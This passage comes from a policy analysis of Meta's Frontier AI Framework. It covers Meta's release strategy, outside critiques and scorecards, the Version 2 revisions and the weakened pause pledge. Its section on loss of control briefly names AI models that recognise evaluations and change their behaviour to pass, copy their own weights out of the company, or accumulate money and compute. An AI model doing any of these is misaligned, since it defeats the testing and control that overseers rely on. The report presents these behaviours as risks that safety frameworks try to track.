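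The commercial explanation comes mostly from journalists and analysts, who infer it from Meta's position. In *Meta Superintelligence*, Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) date the company's "real wake-up call" to when it lost its lead in open-weight models to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Kan and colleagues report that Meta then invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, largely to recruit Wang and his best staff. A company that has spent so much to catch up has more to lose by giving its best model to competitors. Axios interpreted the mixed strategy as a hedge, in which Meta releases enough openly to attract developers and keeps private the models that give it an edge. It noted that Alibaba, which had promoted open models, had also begun keeping its strongest ones private.

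Companies can also have commercial reasons to release models openly. Nolan suggested that the August releases might help Meta regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Platformer argued that the policy proposals in Zuckerberg's essay "map neatly to Meta's commercial interests".

Under both explanations, Meta would keep its strongest models closed, since those are the most dangerous and the most valuable. The timing of Muse Spark Open fits the commercial explanation better. Meta promised the weights when Muse Spark 1.2 was its best model on the market, but released them only after it had two newer models to keep closed, one of them much stronger. Safety training may also have contributed to the delay, and Meta apparently accepted a small loss of performance for it. On this evidence, commercial advantage better explains which models Meta opened and when,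 though safety affected how it prepared this one for release.

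## How did outside critics judge the Framework, and did Meta answer them?

The Center for AI Policy, a group that argued for binding AI safety rules in the United States, published one of the first critiques on 6 February 2025, within days of the Framework's release. It welcomed Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release and credited the company for considering attackers with and without state backing. It also raised three objections.

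One of the group's criticisms was that the Framework covers only misuse. In every threat scenario, someone sets out to do harm and the model helps. Experts expected 2025 to be a big year for agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision), so the group found it strange that Meta had not asked how agents could lead to a catastrophe.

Another criticism was that the word "uniquely" narrows the thresholds. The group asked whether a model would still count as dangerous if a second model, or a few human experts, could do the same job.

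The last objection concerned Meta's first tests, which check whether a model has all the capabilities that a threat scenario requires. For a simple chemical weapon, these include specialist knowledge and the ability to explain it to amateurs. A model that has the knowledge but can't explain it clearly might never reach the next round of tests, even though an attacker could use a second model to put its answers into plain English. Meta's "high" threshold does cover partial help of this kind, so the weakness is more in the order of the tests than in the threshold.

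Zach Stein-Perlman, who also wrote about the Framework when it came out, thought the bar for the cyber outcomes was very high. The first outcome requires a break-in to a fully patched corporate network, and many real networks are easier targets. Stein-Perlman found the safeguards unpromising, to the extent that Meta described them, and expected that Meta could easily avoid its promise to stop development. Meta had to stop only if it could not remove the risk "in the proposed deployment context". It could propose a narrower deployment, or point out that very heavy safeguards would work even if they made the model much less useful.

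### Two equally capable models

Invented numbers can illustrate the objection to "uniquely." Suppose Meta and a rival each build a model that can coach groups of amateurs through making a known chemical weapon. Either model would raise the share of groups that succeed from 1% without AI to 10%.

If the rival releases its model first, Meta's testers can let their control group use it. Both groups then succeed 10% of the time, the measured uplift is zero, and Meta can release its own model. If Meta finishes first, its model raises the success rate from 1% to 10%, and Meta has to withhold it. If both companies followed this rule, they would both hold back, but if one had no such rule, it could release its model and the other could then follow.

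The second model can also add to the danger. Suppose each model's refusals fail for half the groups that try it, independently of the other's. Adding the second model then raises the share of groups that get help from half to three-quarters.

There is still a good case for measuring risk against what already exists. If an equally capable model is free to download, withholding Meta's does little to stop attackers, who will use the other one, but it does deprive laboratories and security teams that would have used Meta's model for good. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, report the Frontier Model Forum's related argument that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors continue with weaker safeguards.

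Other companies took a similar approach. Google DeepMind compares its models with "widely available" ones, and Anthropic's policy at the time let it lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent protections had already created the danger. Stelling and colleagues point out that such clauses make each company's standard depend on the other companies' standards, so one company's lapse lowers the baseline for all.

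The comparison is a reasonable way to decide whether one more release increases risk, but it does not show whether the total risk has become intolerable. Meta had promised in Seoul to define that point.

### What SaferAI scored

The most detailed assessment of the 2025 text is by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit. They scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria are grouped into four areas, each counting for a quarter of the total. Scores for each criterion range from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, and firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more checked it.

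| Area | Meta | Median | Best company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Risk governance | 15% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Overall | 21% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

Meta came fourth, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped write G42's policy. All the scores are low because the benchmark is deliberately demanding. A company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would score just over 50%.

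Meta did best at describing dangers. It had the highest score of the twelve for modelling how harm could occur (41%) and scored 75% for naming the outcomes it wants to prevent. It scored zero for open-ended searches for unknown risks before release. It scored 10% for the standard its deployment safeguards must meet, because it promised to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining them.

The treatment score reflects a gap in Meta's promise to try to break its own safeguards. The promise covered only models Meta was not considering for external release, so it left out open models, which matters a lot for a company that releases weights.

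In the appendix, Stelling and colleagues divide the governance score into six parts. Meta received 30% for decision-making, 21% for advice and challenge, 5% for audit, 0% for oversight, 3% for culture and 33% for transparency. Its best single mark was 75%, for explaining how it decides whether to go ahead with a model. It received 10% for saying who is responsible for each risk. It got zero for an executive risk officer, a central risk team, an internal audit function, a board committee on risk and a way for employees to report breaches. Audit and oversight each make up a fifth of the governance score, so Meta lost 39 of the 100 available points on those two parts.

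A zero here means Meta did not mention the body in the Framework, though it may still have had one. Version 2 describes roles for the board and an internal compliance function. A company can also earn points for promises it doesn't keep. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after committing in its policy to share evaluation results.

This focus on written promises explains most of the disagreement with other rankings, which also count safety research and model cards. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. They credit Meta's more explicit commitments on risk modelling and monitoring after release, and say that Google DeepMind left itself more discretion. They report that AI Lab Watch, a separate scorecard of AI companies' safety, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. A one-point lead means little on a scale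 whose middle steps are 25 points apart, but the difference between the rankings suggests that Meta compared better with Google DeepMind on promises than on practice.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers both what companies promise and what they do. The institute is a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. For this edition, seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, read evidence on nine companies and gave them letter grades in six areas. One area is safety frameworks, which the institute divides into the same four parts as SaferAI does.

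Meta's overall grade was D in summer and winter 2025 and D+ in summer 2026. Its grade for safety frameworks rose from D+ in summer 2025 to C- a year later. The 2025 grades cover the original Framework. The 2026 grades cover Version 2, which Meta published eight weeks before the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. The institute's findings mention loss-of-control provisions that appear only in that version.

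The improvement moved Meta from sixth place to fourth, but its score of 1.32, on a scale where an A is 4.0, was still well below Google DeepMind's 2.01. It is hard to say how much of the rise came from Version 2, because the reviewers chose their own weights and the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

The reviewers praised Meta's threat modelling but considered its coverage of chemical and biological risks inadequate. They also complained that Meta had narrowed the range of risks it covered, had not disclosed its thresholds and had given the board no power over deployment. The institute recommended measurable thresholds and a way to audit the framework. It found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable as written, but said the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

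### What changed in Version 2

Meta doesn't mention any of these critics in Version 2. The institute notes that compliance deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching when companies updated their policies, so the law may have influenced the updates more than the critics did. The Center for AI Policy had objected that nothing in the United States required Meta to keep its promises, but California's SB 53 now provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues say, however, that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

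Whatever the reason, several of the changes closely match the objections. Meta added loss of control as a third risk domain, which it defines as people losing, with no feasible way to regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. This could begin with people losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment or to monitor it in operation, and Meta tests for both. For the first, testers check whether the model can complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. If it can, they test whether it can do the work of a senior research engineer, or recognise an evaluation and change its behaviour to pass.

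This addresses much of the complaint that Meta considered only misuse. But the thresholds don't yet cover a model that copies its own weights out of the company, or one that gathers money and computing power for itself. Meta still lists both as emerging risks it wants to study further. The institute's reviewers gave Meta an F for existential safety and described the industry's efforts in this area, including Meta's new provisions, as "entirely inadequate".

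Meta largely replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute", which it defines as being "a material factor" in an outcome. A model can be a material factor even if another model would have served as well, so in the example of the two chemical weapons models, Meta could no longer clear its own by pointing to the rival's. In the cyber scenarios, Meta now compares costs with what attackers could do without frontier AI. Similarly, it now judges whether an outcome is new by what people could achieve without general-purpose AI. The change is incomplete because the control group in an uplift study may still use "existing AI models".

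Meta's cyber outcomes are now broader in one respect and narrower in another. They cover networks with typical security for their kind, whereas Meta previously required best-practice security, and this partly meets Stein-Perlman's objection. However, the attack must now also cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Meta's harder cyber tests include whether a model can automate any single step that currently holds attackers back, so a model no longer needs every capability to raise concern.

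The reviewers' complaint about undisclosed thresholds is only partly right, because Meta publishes a numerical threshold for the first two cyber outcomes. Testers give the model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If its success rate stays below 75% in every category, Meta rates the risk moderate or lower. If the rate reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk high and does not deploy the model in that setting until testers have tried it on realistic networks and software. Meta gives no comparable figure for when a model's chemical or biological skills become high risk.

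Meta does give figures for how often a model should refuse dangerous biological requests, but they are low. On one test, its example of an acceptable result includes safe responses to at least 80% of requests, or at least 40% when users use tricks to get around refusals. Meta says it may ask for more where the capabilities or the deployment are riskier.

The new testing rules are a clear improvement for open releases. Meta now promises to test safeguards on models it plans to release as well as on those it keeps, and to consider attackers who retrain an open-weight model. It also promises to train such a model further on dangerous skills before release, to estimate how capable an attacker could make it.

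The other large addition is a promise to publish a preparedness report for each open or closed release of a frontier model. Each report is to cover the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for deployment, and to explain any redactions as far as Meta safely can. In 2025 Meta said only that it planned to keep sharing information through things like model cards and research papers. Meta set no fixed deadline for the new reports, saying only that it will publish them "in a timely manner". The report on Muse Spark, its first model under Version 2, came out twenty days after the model. Meta also says it would update a report when a model moves from closed to open release, which would let outsiders check whether it reassessed the risk.

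There is still no promise of an independent audit.

### Did Meta weaken its promise to pause?

The Future of Life Institute lists Meta among four companies that "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally. In the 2025 introduction, Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development". In Version 2, Meta cut those words from the matching sentence and referred readers to the table of thresholds, where it changed "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

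Yet in the table, Meta says it will continue to develop a critical model "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels", so it must pause if they are not. In the stricter explanation below the table, Meta says it will continue only once it has completed its risk assessments and put in place safeguards that it has shown to reduce the risk to moderate or lower. It also concedes that the security such a model needs is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because too few people could have access to the weights. Despite the heading, this amounts to a pause in practice.

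More models could now reach the critical threshold, because a model can meet either of two tests. The new test is whether continued development would itself contribute substantially to a threat scenario, whether or not other models could do the same. The old test still applies to a model that would uniquely enable a threat scenario if Meta cannot remove the risk in the proposed deployment. Stein-Perlman's loophole about narrowing the deployment therefore remains, but only under the old test.

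However, Meta dropped the procedure for staff to pause first and investigate afterwards. Stelling and colleagues had called the combination of a clear commitment and a clear process "highly commendable", and found it at no other company. Meta also doesn't define "acceptable levels" in the table, so the term can be read more loosely than the explanation below the table allows.

It is therefore fair to say that Meta "weakened" its promise to pause development, though "voided" is too strong. On paper, the pause covers more models than before, and Meta must now show that its safeguards work before it resumes. But an outsider would find it harder to tell whether Meta had broken the promise, because Meta could continue development and argue that the risks were acceptable.

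Meta disclosed the new heading in its change log but gave no justification for it, although Version 2 promises that the log will record one for each modification. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic published extensive reasoning for removing its own unilateral pause commitment in February 2026.
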